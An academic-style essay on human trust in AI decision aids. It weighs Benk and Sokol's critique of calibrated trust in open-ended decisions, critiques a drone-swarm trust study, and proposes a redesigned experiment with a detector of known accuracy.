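In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to calibrated trust as a general goal for AI that helps people make decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

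Benk and Sokol base their argument on the difference between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where they are not. To calibrate trust, someone has to know which answers are correct. But large-world problems may have no correct answer, and people's goals may change as they decide, partly because of the AI. Researchers who study only whether people accept a recommendation also overlook whether the person was considering the right options. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out their goals and choose a way of deciding.

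Benk and Sokol discuss the argument that trust calibration only needs a better formal basis. One proposal uses statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome. Benk and Sokol argue that this works only when the problem is already well defined.

A stronger reply is that large-world decisions contain small-world questions. The hiker still needs to know whether to believe the tool about which path is shorter, and misplaced trust there would make her decision worse. Calibrated trust is then necessary for a good decision but not sufficient. Benk and Sokol allow for this, since they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

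A drone search involves both factual questions and judgment calls. A picture either shows a casualty or it doesn't, so an operator's trust in a detector can be right or wrong. Deciding whether to send a tired rescue team onto a cliff at night would still take judgment, even with a perfect detector.

### Why the swarm experiment can't show over-trust

The trust scores from the drone-swarm search by Abioye and colleagues can't show whether operators trusted the swarm too much. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The swarm experiment has no such evidence, because the pictures came from a prepared database, the drones didn't judge them, and nobody defined what counted as reliable for the swarm.

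Whether operators trusted the simulated drones too little or too much depends on how reliability is defined. If it means carrying out orders, the drones were apparently close to perfect, and low trust would be unwarranted. If it means reaching the targets, even that low trust might be too high, because operators classified little more than half of them. But that figure partly reflects the operators' own performance, since they set much of their own pace.

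A new version of the experiment could include a detector that correctly classifies 90% of daylight pictures and 60% of those taken at dusk. Operators would judge each picture before and after seeing the detector's answer. Every few minutes, they would estimate how many of its next ten "casualty" marks will be right, and how many of the next ten pictures it leaves unmarked will show nobody.
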